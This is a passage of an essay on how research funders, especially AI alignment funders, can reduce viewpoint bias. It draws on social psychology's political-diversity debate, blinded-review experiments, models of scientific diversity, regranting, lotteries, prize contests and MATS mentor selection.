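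Freedom to back unusual work is also of little use to a grantmaker who can't tell which unusual work is good. According to the announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure, full-time grantmakers rarely know any area deeply unless they already have years of experience in it, so they find it hard to become confident in overlooked or "low status" ideas. The fund had tried to solve this by relying on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. They know more about the work, but there are few of them, and other funders want their advice too.

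## What debates about uniform viewpoints in other fields show

Funders are unlikely to notice a mistake they share with everyone they consult. Social psychologists have argued for decades about whether this has happened in their own field, where most researchers are politically liberal.

### The argument about social psychology

Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) begin *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* by describing how politically uniform the field has become. In the 1920s, American psychology professors were as likely to report voting Republican as Democrat. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than 11 to 1.

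They then argue that shared values can damage research without anyone in the field noticing, for example when researchers build their values into what they measure. One study of "denial of environmental realities" counted people as in denial partly because they thought the Earth had plenty of natural resources if people learned to develop them. Someone can believe this because they are optimistic about technology, without denying any fact.

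Researchers may also avoid certain questions. According to Duarte and colleagues, social psychologists assumed for decades that stereotypes were inaccurate, until Clark McCauley, one of the field's few conservatives, tested the assumption in the 1970s.

A third risk is that researchers misdescribe people they disagree with. In one experiment, people with authoritarian right-wing attitudes favoured compulsory Christian prayer in schools over compulsory Muslim prayer, while people without those attitudes opposed both, which made the second group look more consistent. When Crawford repeated the experiment with voluntary prayer, the second group favoured Muslim prayer over Christian prayer.

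The next premise is that a wider range of political views would reduce these errors. Nobody has found a way to rid individuals of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. But people are good at finding faults in arguments they dislike, so a field with more dissenters should catch more mistakes. The direct evidence is thin. Duarte and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment in which pairs of one liberal and one conservative found more creative solutions than like-minded pairs did, but one of the problems was how a person of average talent could become famous, which is quite different from finding errors in research.

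Their last claim is that hostility and discrimination partly explain why the field has so few conservatives. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this, because even if conservatives simply preferred other careers, the field would still lack people who might question its assumptions.

Duarte and colleagues worry that researchers may collectively fail to reach the truth about politically charged topics, such as prejudice and inequality, if nobody frames the questions differently. They limit their conclusion to these topics and don't claim that most studies of them are wrong.

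### Who would discriminate

Much of the evidence for discrimination comes from *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* (Inbar and Lammers, 2012). Inbar and Lammers asked social and personality psychologists whether they would mark down a paper or grant application that seemed to take a conservative perspective. They also asked about inviting a conservative colleague to a symposium and about choosing between two equally qualified job candidates, one more liberal than the other. The table gives the share who answered "somewhat" or more.

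| Decision | Would do this themselves | Thought colleagues would |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 19% | 34% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 24% | 37% |
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14% | 30% |
| Hiring | 38% | 44% |

Inbar and Lammers invited 1,939 people to take this survey, and only 292 (15%) did. Their ages, sexes and nationalities resembled those of the professional society's members, but people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The questions were hypothetical, and none were about marking down work with a liberal perspective. Some respondents may have objected to any political slant in a paper. Inbar and Lammers reply that this wouldn't explain why respondents who were more liberal were more willing to discriminate, especially in hiring, where the correlation was 0.44. They also think people would understate their bias when asked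 directly.

Duarte and colleagues describe two experiments that tested reviewers' behavior. In a 1975 experiment, psychologists read a manuscript that compared the mental health of left-wing student activists with that of other students. More liberal reviewers rated the manuscript more publishable, and its statistics more adequate, when the results showed that the activists were healthier. Less liberal reviewers showed no such difference. In a 1985 experiment, researchers sent proposals to 150 ethics boards, which approved studies of discrimination against white men less often than otherwise identical studies of discrimination against minorities. Like Mahoney's referees, these reviewers treated the same methods differently depending on the conclusion.

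An earlier survey of 508 people by Inbar and Lammers found that the field was less uniform than its members thought. Only 4% called themselves conservative on social issues, but 18% did on economic issues and 10% on foreign policy. Respondents thought the average colleague was more liberal on economic issues and foreign policy than the average respondent was. Conservatives who expect a hostile reaction may keep quiet, which makes other conservatives feel more alone.

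### Replies and a test of replication

The journal that published Duarte and colleagues' article also printed 33 commentaries. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, reports that none disputed that political uniformity could in principle distort the field's conclusions. The commentators disagreed mainly about the remedy. Andrew Gelman and Neil Gross had seen no evidence that social sciences with more political variety generally produce better research. Peter Ditto and colleagues pointed out that conservatives are biased too, so recruiting more of them might broaden the questions researchers ask without helping the field reach the truth any faster. David Funder thought that the field would have to correct its own biases, because conservatives would not be joining it in large numbers any time soon.

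Other commentators questioned the diagnosis. Two argued that American Democrats are moderates by international standards, so a field full of them isn't necessarily left-wing. Kevin Binning and David Sears argued that there had been no great shift, because psychologists who study political issues had defined social problems from a liberal perspective since at least the 1930s.

Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, tested one consequence of the argument. If liberal reviewers go easy on findings they like, more of those findings should be wrong and fail to replicate. The team used 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had already tried to replicate. Doctoral students and members of the American public, from across the political spectrum, judged from each abstract whether the findings leaned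 liberal or conservative. The team had registered its analysis in advance and included people who expected different results, among them Crawford, from the group that had raised the concern.

Findings with a liberal slant replicated as often as those with a conservative slant, regardless of who judged the slant. Strong statistical evidence in the original study predicted replication much more consistently than slant did. Findings with a stronger slant in either direction may have replicated less often, but the evidence for this was modest.

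This is the best available evidence against the idea that liberal bias has filled the journals with false liberal findings. It is much weaker evidence about the other risks. Researchers could repeat the study of environmental denial many times and get the same numbers while still giving the scale the wrong name. A replication also cannot reveal a study that nobody thought of doing. The sample included only articles that had replications, and PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* quotes the team's warning that the sample did not fully represent the field.

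Two members of the team argue in the Scientific American article *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* that peer review guards against groupthink because independent reviewers find different faults in the same paper. But reviewers who disagree about many things can still share an assumption, as the TASTE raters may have done about the value of experiments on current models.

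### Whose name is on the statement

In economics, the dispute is about schools of thought as well as party politics. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. One group saw the statements without names. The other participants saw each statement randomly attributed to either a mainstream author or someone outside or further from the mainstream.

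Average agreement was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 when a claim carried a mainstream name. It was 0.26 points lower (about a fifth of a standard deviation) with a less mainstream name and 0.41 points lower with no name. Yet 82% of participants said that people should reject a claim only because of its content.

A less mainstream name therefore did better than no name, which suggests that economists were partly deferring to any well-known scholar. However, the people who saw no names had also read a notice explaining that names were left out to make sure they judged the content, which may have made them more critical.

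Trusting some authors more than others isn't necessarily biased, since a good economist's endorsement is evidence. Javdani and Chang argue that if economists were responding only to real differences in credibility, the effect shouldn't depend on their own politics. In their study, however, switching the attributed author to a less mainstream one, who was often also more left-wing, lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right.

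This answer isn't decisive. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, two people with different beliefs can each reasonably distrust a source that the other trusts. The experiment shows that economists' views affect how much weight they give a name, but it doesn't show how much of that weight their evidence justifies. Participation was also low, at very roughly 15%. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in alignment, which could attribute the same argument about deceptive models to a theorist for some readers and to a scientist at an AI company for others.

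### When a leading scientist dies

An influential researcher can also affect who enters a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened in the life sciences after 452 eminent scientists died while still active, comparing their specialities with similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

After a scientist died, former collaborators published about 20% fewer articles in the scientist's speciality, while other people published about 8% more. The additional articles by outsiders drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

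Few of the scientists were journal editors or helped award grants when they died, so most had not kept rivals out directly. Outsiders were slower to enter specialities that were close-knit or where the dead scientist's collaborators controlled funding or publication. Some outsiders may have stayed away because they expected hostility, and others because they thought it unwise to compete with the best person in the speciality. The study can't show whether the leaders' views were wrong.

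### Why a field might want variety

Philosophers of science have given a reason for variety that applies even if nobody is biased. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that the best choice for each scientist may be a poor choice for the whole community. If everyone works on the most promising approach, the last person to join adds very little, and nobody is working on an alternative in case the favourite fails.

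Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two agendas, exactly one of which can succeed. If n people work on the right one, their chance of solving the problem is n / (n + 20), so 20 people have a 50% chance and 100 people have an 83% chance. The table shows how a funder should divide the researchers.

| Confidence in the favoured agenda | Best division | Chance of success if all 100 work on the favourite | Chance of success with the best division |
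|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57 and 43 | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 85 and 15 | 75% | 77% |
| 98% | 100 and 0 | 82% | 82% |

At 60% confidence, variety is extremely valuable. At 90% it helps a little, and at 98% the second agenda no longer merits even one researcher. The exact numbers depend on how quickly adding people stops helping, but the case for variety should weaken as evidence accumulates.

A funder could follow this table without employing anyone who believes in the second agenda, but an evaluator who doubts that agenda may struggle to find the best 15 people to work on it. Kitcher also argued that ambitious scientists may spread out across approaches without being told to, because someone who joins a less crowded approach can expect a larger share of the credit if it works. That incentive disappears if evaluators treat joining the less popular agenda as a sign of poor taste.

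Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) examines how variety can disappear too early. In his model, scientists use whichever of two methods they currently think is better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. If the better method happens to produce poor results early on and everybody hears about them, they may all abandon it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

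Zollman's main example is the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found none, and most researchers dropped the idea. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause many ulcers.

As a simpler example, suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this. Four teams each try the new method five times and drop it if it works less than half the time. Each team has a 32% chance of dropping the better method. If they never see each other's results, the chance that all four drop it is only 1%. If they pool their 20 results and decide together, the chance is 13%. But when the teams work separately, 78% of the time at least one goes back to the worse method, and it needs to hear from the others to learn that it was wrong.

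Zollman found a similar tradeoff. Scientists who communicated less reached the right answer more often, but took longer. Stubborn scientists could also preserve variety, even if everyone shared their results. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, the variety lasted too long and the community did worse. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and two methods of nearly equal quality.

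### How varied alignment research is

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, done for the company AE Studio. Respondents generally didn't think that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that alignment research was on track to succeed. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), and least enthusiastic about theory.

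People who wanted wider coverage also preferred the popular agendas, perhaps because, as Kitcher's argument suggests, each researcher can back the favourite while wishing that more people worked on something else. These people may also have wanted new approaches that weren't theoretical.

AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong, so people who avoid the forum are probably underrepresented. The company also says it wants to pursue neglected approaches, and it chose which results to emphasise. In written comments, respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. But a language model summarised these comments, and Berg and colleagues selected the main points from its summary, so it is unclear how many people held this view.

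The respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues ranked research directions, but they were worse at predicting beliefs about the future. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, yet they thought most of their colleagues did. As in social psychology, someone with a common opinion could have mistaken it for an unusual one.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a larger mistake in a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists. Respondents expected other effective altruists to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but they actually preferred causes such as global health and animal welfare. Funding matched their predictions more closely than their own views, so they may have inferred the community's opinion from what its largest funders paid for. If applicants in alignment do the same, a concentrated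 group of funders could make its own worldview look like the field's consensus.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions connect people who share ideas from effective altruism and related movements. These channels could spread common views, but they also help newcomers learn the subject, and the study doesn't measure how much the people in them agree.

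In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from major AI conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as social bias. This suggests that safety researchers seldom work closely with a group that might question their priorities. It isn't evidence of prejudice, because people mostly write papers with others who study the same thing. The division between theorists and experimentalists within alignment is a separate matter.

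### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Some of Duarte and colleagues' concerns apply readily to judgments of research taste. When MATS scored applicants against a reference ranking of AI risks, it treated a disputed judgment as the correct answer, much as the study of environmental denial did.

Alignment researchers also resemble social psychologists in their politics. About 55% of AE Studio's respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. This skew could matter for work on regulation, but it is hard to see how it would affect whether an interpretability method finds a hidden goal.

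The main difference from psychology is that beliefs about how hard alignment is are part of the subject, and an evaluator needs them to estimate whether a project will help. A psychologist's political party is separate from psychology, so a liberal and a conservative can agree on how to measure prejudice and still vote differently.

Inbar and Lammers draw a related distinction. They say geologists needn't accept colleagues who think the Earth is flat, because that belief is false, whereas political and moral beliefs often can't be true or false. Claims about alignment are factual, like claims about the shape of the Earth, so evaluators may eventually be right to reject some of them. But the evidence is still much too weak to dismiss every rival view this way.

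This also means that alignment has no obvious target for how varied its views should be. Critics of social psychology can at least compare the field with the general population. Even so, Jussim (2023) only speculates that scepticism about politicised topics starts to fail when one side outnumbers the other by about three to one, and admits that there is no empirical answer. In alignment, a three-to-one split might be too little disagreement on a question with little evidence, and too much once the evidence is strong.

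The scientists in Zollman's model eventually learn which method works because every trial gives them evidence about it. Alignment researchers disagree about what their results show about future models, so if a funder supports several worldviews until the evidence favours one, each group may think the evidence already favours its own.

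## Procedures that reduce viewpoint bias

A funder that can't yet tell which worldview is right can still change the conditions under which each evaluator judges an application, or change how it combines their judgments. Researchers have tested only a few of these procedures, mostly to see whether they reduce other kinds of bias.

### Hiding names

Hiding applicants' names is meant to stop evaluators from favouring friends and famous people. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested this at a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, and only one group could see the authors' names and institutions. Most of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group.

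The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, reviewers who could see the names had 1.63 times the odds of giving a positive review if an author was famous, 1.58 times if an author was from a top university, and 2.10 times if an author was from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. The last increase would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. Reviewers who saw names also volunteered to read fewer papers, an average of 19.9 compared with 24.9 for blinded reviewers, and favored papers from top institutions.

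These figures may overstate the bias. The measure of quality came from only two reviewers per paper, and the correlation between their scores was 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, a measure this noisy will miss some of the difference, which will then look like an effect of fame. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many final decisions would have changed. Its only measure of similarity between reviewers and authors was nationality, and reviewers didn't detectably favor papers from their own country.

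Later studies found mixed results. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But blinded and unblinded review shared only 40% of their top-rated submissions, partly because both were noisy. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports a smaller effect on prestige bias than the researchers had hoped for, and more disagreement between reviewers when names were hidden. If reviewers agree partly because they all admire the same authors, hiding the names removes an error they share, so more disagreement isn't necessarily a drawback.

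The main drawback of hiding names is that evaluators can't see the applicant's record, which may be the best evidence they have. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would stop hiding names, partly because reviewers had too little information and anonymity was hard to maintain. They also cite software that identified 40–50% of authors from anonymous papers, and 80% of those who had published at least 100 papers. In a small alignment agenda, an experienced evaluator might identify authors as often.

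Blinding also can't hide the research agenda being judged. Ballantyne and Celniker, in *No Peeking* (2024), recommend hiding any information that isn't good evidence for the question a reviewer has to answer. An author's name, for example, is usually weak evidence of whether an experiment has proper controls. But some information is both relevant and biasing. They imagine an old-fashioned reviewer who is irritated by new statistical methods but can't judge a paper without knowing which methods it used. Similarly, nobody can judge whether the mathematician from the opening example has chosen a good problem without knowing what the problem is.

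### Separating the premise from the execution

A procedure can also hide the biasing information only until the evaluator has given a score. In tiered review, which Ballantyne and Celniker describe, a reviewer scores a study's methods before seeing its results. This should stop the results from affecting the methods score, as they did with Mahoney's referees. Some journals go further and accept a study based on its question and methods before anyone has collected the data.

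A funder could withhold the section of a grant proposal that explains why the work matters. A reviewer of the graduate's proposal would first score how likely the experiment is to show whether a second team can find a model's hidden goal, assuming that is worth knowing. The reviewer would read the argument for the project and judge its premise only after submitting that score. Experts would often guess the premise, but they would at least have to judge the plan separately first.

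Different people could also complete the two forms. MATS mentors' four separate ratings of each fellow mostly rise and fall together, so asking the same person for another rating may achieve little. A funder could also ask evaluators to estimate the probability that each agenda's premise is true once, before they read any applications, and use the same figure for every proposal in that agenda. Nobody could then lower the estimate for an applicant they disliked, or penalise the same disagreement twice.

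This would take reviewers more time, and giving an agenda a single figure could be unfair to a project that would be useful even if the premise were false. Open Philanthropy asked some of these questions separately when it reviewed MIRI, but it didn't compare the results with those of an ordinary review. No alignment funder has published such a comparison.

### Criteria and interviews

Written criteria are meant to stop evaluators from changing their standards to suit a candidate, for example by deciding how much importance and tractability count only after seeing who would benefit. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments on hiring a police chief, discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria in advance. But the discrimination later failed to replicate, so this is weak evidence.

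Fixed criteria can also reflect the worldview of whoever wrote them. The criterion "Will produce results within a year" favours experiments over theory, even though it sounds neutral. A funder could ask people with opposing research agendas to look for such wording before applications open.

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer against written examples. An interviewer can't skip the hard questions for a likeable candidate, as one of Rivera's bankers did. Hiring studies have generally found that structured interviews predict job performance better than free conversation does, but they may not predict research taste better. Someone still has to decide what a good answer is, and the questions themselves can favor a viewpoint. "What result would make you abandon this approach?" has good answers under any worldview, while "Why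 will current methods fail on superintelligence?" assumes that they will. Structured interviews also take time to prepare, and the questions soon leak to applicants.

### Choosing reviewers and checking their understanding

A mix of close and distant reviewers can combine a specialist's knowledge with the judgment of someone who has less at stake. The mix should be the same for every proposal. Otherwise, one proposal can outscore another only because of who read it. Suppose specialists score work in their own subject 0.9 points lower than outsiders do, about the gap Boudreau and colleagues found between the closest and most distant evaluators. If outsiders would give two proposals a 6 each, one read by two specialists and an outsider will average 5.4, while one read by a specialist and two outsiders will average 5.7.

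A funder concerned about viewpoint bias should also vary what the specialists believe. For an interpretability proposal, it could choose two interpretability researchers, one who accepts the premise and one who doubts it, and see whether their scores for execution differ. The main difficulty is finding skeptical specialists, because few people spend years mastering an agenda they think is hopeless. Former members of an agenda may be the best candidates, though they may also be unusually hostile to it.

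Evaluators may also reject an agenda because they have misunderstood it. To catch this, a funder could ask anyone who rejects a proposal because of its premise to write a paragraph defending that premise. Two people who accept the premise would then judge whether the paragraph fairly states their reasons. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar exercise, the ideological Turing test, for political opinions.

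This exercise could have tested Soares's prediction that an adviser who understood exactly why MIRI cared about a problem would see some relevance in its paper. It might take an evaluator half an hour per agenda, plus the time of the people who check the paragraph. But an evaluator could describe a view perfectly and still give it too little weight, or pass by repeating its supporters' favourite phrases. Discussion alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the researchers in TASTE agreed no more often after talking in pairs, but we don't know whether the written exercise would do better.

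### Letting one strong supporter fund a proposal

All these procedures are meant to improve each evaluator's judgment. A funder can also accept that evaluators will disagree and let one strong supporter outweigh several doubters.

A scoring scale can slightly reduce viewpoint bias by giving extra weight to a reviewer's strong support. The conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied gave 6 points for a paper the reviewer would fight for, 3 for an ordinary acceptance, −2 for a borderline paper, −4 for a rejection and −6 for a strong rejection. A paper with one enthusiastic supporter and one ordinary rejection would total 2 points, one more than a paper with an acceptance and a borderline score, whereas the two would tie on an evenly spaced scale. Tomkins and colleagues didn't test whether this scale led to better choices.

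The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies much more heavily on individual supporters in its S-process. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, each evaluator, or "recommender", draws a curve showing how valuable an extra dollar would be to an applicant at different levels of funding. Recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applications. The donors draw similar curves for how much money they want each recommender to direct, and can make final adjustments to the grants.

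In the version SFF used for an earlier round, a recommender set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how steeply the value fell in between. The software then went through the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant that recommender thought would benefit most.

Suppose one of six recommenders values the first dollar for the mathematician at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $300,000. The recommender values every dollar for their next-best option at 4. The software will give the mathematician $180,000, the point where the value of another dollar falls to 4, even if the other five recommenders think the work is worthless. They can't block the grant, so the process offers little protection against a project that one person likes and the others think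 is dangerous.

The curves can also reward applicants for asking for more. If the mathematician had convinced the recommender that $600,000 would be useful, the same calculation would have given $360,000. A recommender in the earlier round noticed this problem and advised applicants who wanted money to ask for a lot.

The S-process can only fund what at least one recommender likes, so its results depend on who the recommenders are. The earlier round distributed $9.6 million, and by the same recommender's account most of it went to organisations with explicit effective altruism branding, although SFF has no formal connection to that movement. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, chose the recommenders partly for variety of perspective and partly at random, but most of them still thought in broadly similar ways.

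The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changes its recommenders every round, so a rejected applicant who reapplies will probably face different people. For 2026 it planned six recommenders for its main track and three each for its freedom and fairness tracks, and publicly asked for suggestions of whom to invite. A round takes six to eight months, but successful applicants for its small early grants usually get the money within a month of approval. SFF hasn't published a comparison of its procedure, the S-process, with ordinary panel review, so it is unclear how much the procedure itself changes what gets funded.

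### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets, and each looks for projects to support without even a shared meeting. According to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund gives its AI safety regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors, or about $15,000 per grant.

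Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because most of the benefit comes from rare hits. Its main example is Timaeus, a research organisation that four regrantors helped to start with $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. This is good evidence that regrantors can find promising people early. But a list of successes doesn't show whether another funder would have supported Timaeus anyway, or what the regrantors missed. Two of the four regrantors were Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Kidd of MATS, so the case also doesn't show that regranting helps people whom the field's leaders overlook.

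The regrantors explain their grants publicly, and Manifund thinks that early comments from Hubinger and Kidd helped Timaeus raise more money from SFF. Publishing reasons makes it easier to hold regrantors to account, but it can also spread one person's mistake to other funders. Many of the 2025 regrantors had earlier received grants through Manifund. They know what it is like to need money for an unusual project, but a programme that chooses new judges from the people its old judges liked could preserve the same taste for years.

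### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which applications are good enough to fund, and the funder then picks among those at random. This prevents a slight preference for one kind of applicant from settling every close decision. Funders in Germany, Switzerland and New Zealand have used such lotteries, and the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, introduced one in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000.

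The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round. About 60% of applications passed the quality threshold in each round. The table compares applicants and winners before and after partial randomisation was introduced.

| Group | Share of applications before | Share of awards before | Share of applications after | Share of awards after |
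|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Most of the change in who won seems to come from a change in who applied. If Asian and Asian British applicants had kept their earlier success rate relative to others, the rise in applications alone would have raised their share of awards from 11% to about 16%. The remaining percentage point may be due to rounding. Both groups still won slightly less than their share of applications, possibly because reviewers still decided who entered the lottery.

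Thomas, Barnett and Emond's *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (2025) compared the lottery scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships to check whether the lottery caused the rise in applications. It found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian people. Applicants may have expected a fairer hearing or an easier application. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants accepted the result more readily.

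None of this shows whether a lottery helps people with unpopular ideas, because the Academy reported applicants' backgrounds and institutions but not their views. The Academy also doesn't yet know how the research turned out, which is one reason it extended the trial to 2028.

A lottery could partly offset viewpoint bias, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose a funder can support 20% of its applicants, who are split equally between two agendas, and the two groups are equally good. Reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, but bias lowers the scores for one agenda by half a standard deviation. If the funder supports the highest-scoring applicants, that agenda gets 33% of the grants. If the funder instead holds a lottery among the top 60%, it gets 42%. The lottery removes about half of the agenda's shortfall from an equal share. The rest remains because biased scores still determine who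 enters the lottery.

The lottery also discards information the reviewers had about which projects were best. If scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true project quality, and bias is ignored, the average winner would be 0.70 standard deviations better than the average applicant if the funder took the top scores, but only 0.32 better with the lottery. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures would be 0.14 and 0.06, so the funder would lose much less. A lottery therefore makes most sense for applications that reviewers can't reliably tell apart, and a funder could still fund the few clear favourites directly. Many alignment proposals may be hard to tell apart, judging by how rarely the TASTE researchers agreed.

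### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A funder can also look for errors in its own worldview before they affect hundreds of decisions. In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI. Its starting figures were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, who had earlier led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI. He estimated that if artificial general intelligence were developed by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of their potential. Anyone who moved this estimate to 7% or 35% could win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

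The fund acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety to admit that the spending was a mistake. It therefore planned to have an independent panel of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, review some of the entries. The panel could recommend prizes for entries it thought the fund had wrongly passed over.

Commenters found other problems. One thought it strange to offer so much for changing one person's views. Another asked why experts' existing critical reviews of the reports behind those views hadn't changed anybody's mind. Several objected to the three-month deadline or to the expectation that entrants would publish on forums the fund's own community used, though the rules allowed other ways to enter. The fund didn't promise to read every entry, so an unknown writer's work might go unread.

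The thresholds could also give a researcher with evidence on both sides a reason to present only one, because a balanced essay might not move the estimate far enough to win. The commenter who raised this suggested paying for any change in proportion to its size. Another replied that small changes are worth much less to a funder because they rarely alter a decision. The contest never tested either argument. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

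In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest that offered $225,000 for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. Open Philanthropy chose employees as judges and kept them anonymous so that entrants couldn't aim at one person's opinions. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if somebody developed AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%.

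The philosopher David Thorstad asked for outside judges, because like-minded groups are prone to groupthink. Schukraft shared the concern and admitted that the panel might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in an unfamiliar style. But he wanted the essays to inform Open Philanthropy's thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to say whether they had. Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling aren't necessarily the ones that are compelling. Both points are reasonable, because only the funder's employees can report whether they have changed their minds, but a biased judge is the least likely to notice a good argument against the bias. The superforecaster panel might have helped, but the 2023 contest had no such panel.

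Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI attracted 135 entries. The six winning essays mostly argued that AI was less dangerous, or further away, than Open Philanthropy thought. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. When asked what had changed, he said he wouldn't interpret the winners as having moved the judges' views "a ton".

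Some readers thought the judges had chosen badly. One of the two top essays argued from interest rates that markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of it and couldn't see why it had won. He also complained that the judges hadn't said which arguments they found useful, so nobody knew what to learn from the result. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the winning essays he had looked at used hopeless methods or offered very weak evidence. Both critics had strong opinions about AI, so their objections could reflect their worldviews as much as any fault in the judging.

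Even a well-judged essay contest leaves the same people in charge of the money. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argues that tolerating dissent within an organisation matters little unless dissenters can also direct funds. He asked whether anyone who expected AI much sooner, or thought it much more dangerous, had controlled substantial grants before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Toby Ord replied that in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the middle estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2034. This shows that some people in the movement expected AGI fairly soon, but not that they controlled any grants. By Yudkowsky's standard, regranting does much more than an essay contest because it gives dissenters a budget.

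### How MATS chose its mentors

MATS combined several of these ideas when it selected mentors for its winter 2024–25 programme. The 87 applicants wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have places for 80. According to *MATS mentor selection*, its staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12. The advisers mostly rated applicants in their own areas, on a scale from 1 to 10, and reported their confidence and any conflicts of interest. The typical applicant had four ratings.

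MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset any bias among the advisers. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them.

Intervention by MATS staff can correct a moderate bias but not a large one. Suppose a theorist deserves a score of 7.2. If the advisers' bias lowers the score by one point, 6.2 is still high enough for MATS to step in. If it lowers the score by 2.5 points, the theorist gets 4.7 and falls out of consideration. The staff also have to guess which kinds of research their advisers undervalue, and their own worldviews will affect the guess.

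The table shows how applicants in each area did. "AI agency" includes agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and work on learning human values.

| Area | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

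Six of the twelve advisers worked on interpretability, yet it had the lowest acceptance rate, which is not what we would expect if advisers had simply favoured their own fields. Six advisers, possibly including some of the same people, worked on control or related testing, which had the highest rate. Specialists may have been strict about interpretability, as the medical evaluators were about their own subjects, or MATS may have wanted to limit the field's most popular area. Only one adviser worked on agent foundations, but AI agency had about an average acceptance rate. MATS doesn't say how many of the six it accepted for the sake of variety, so it's unclear whether the rule made the difference.

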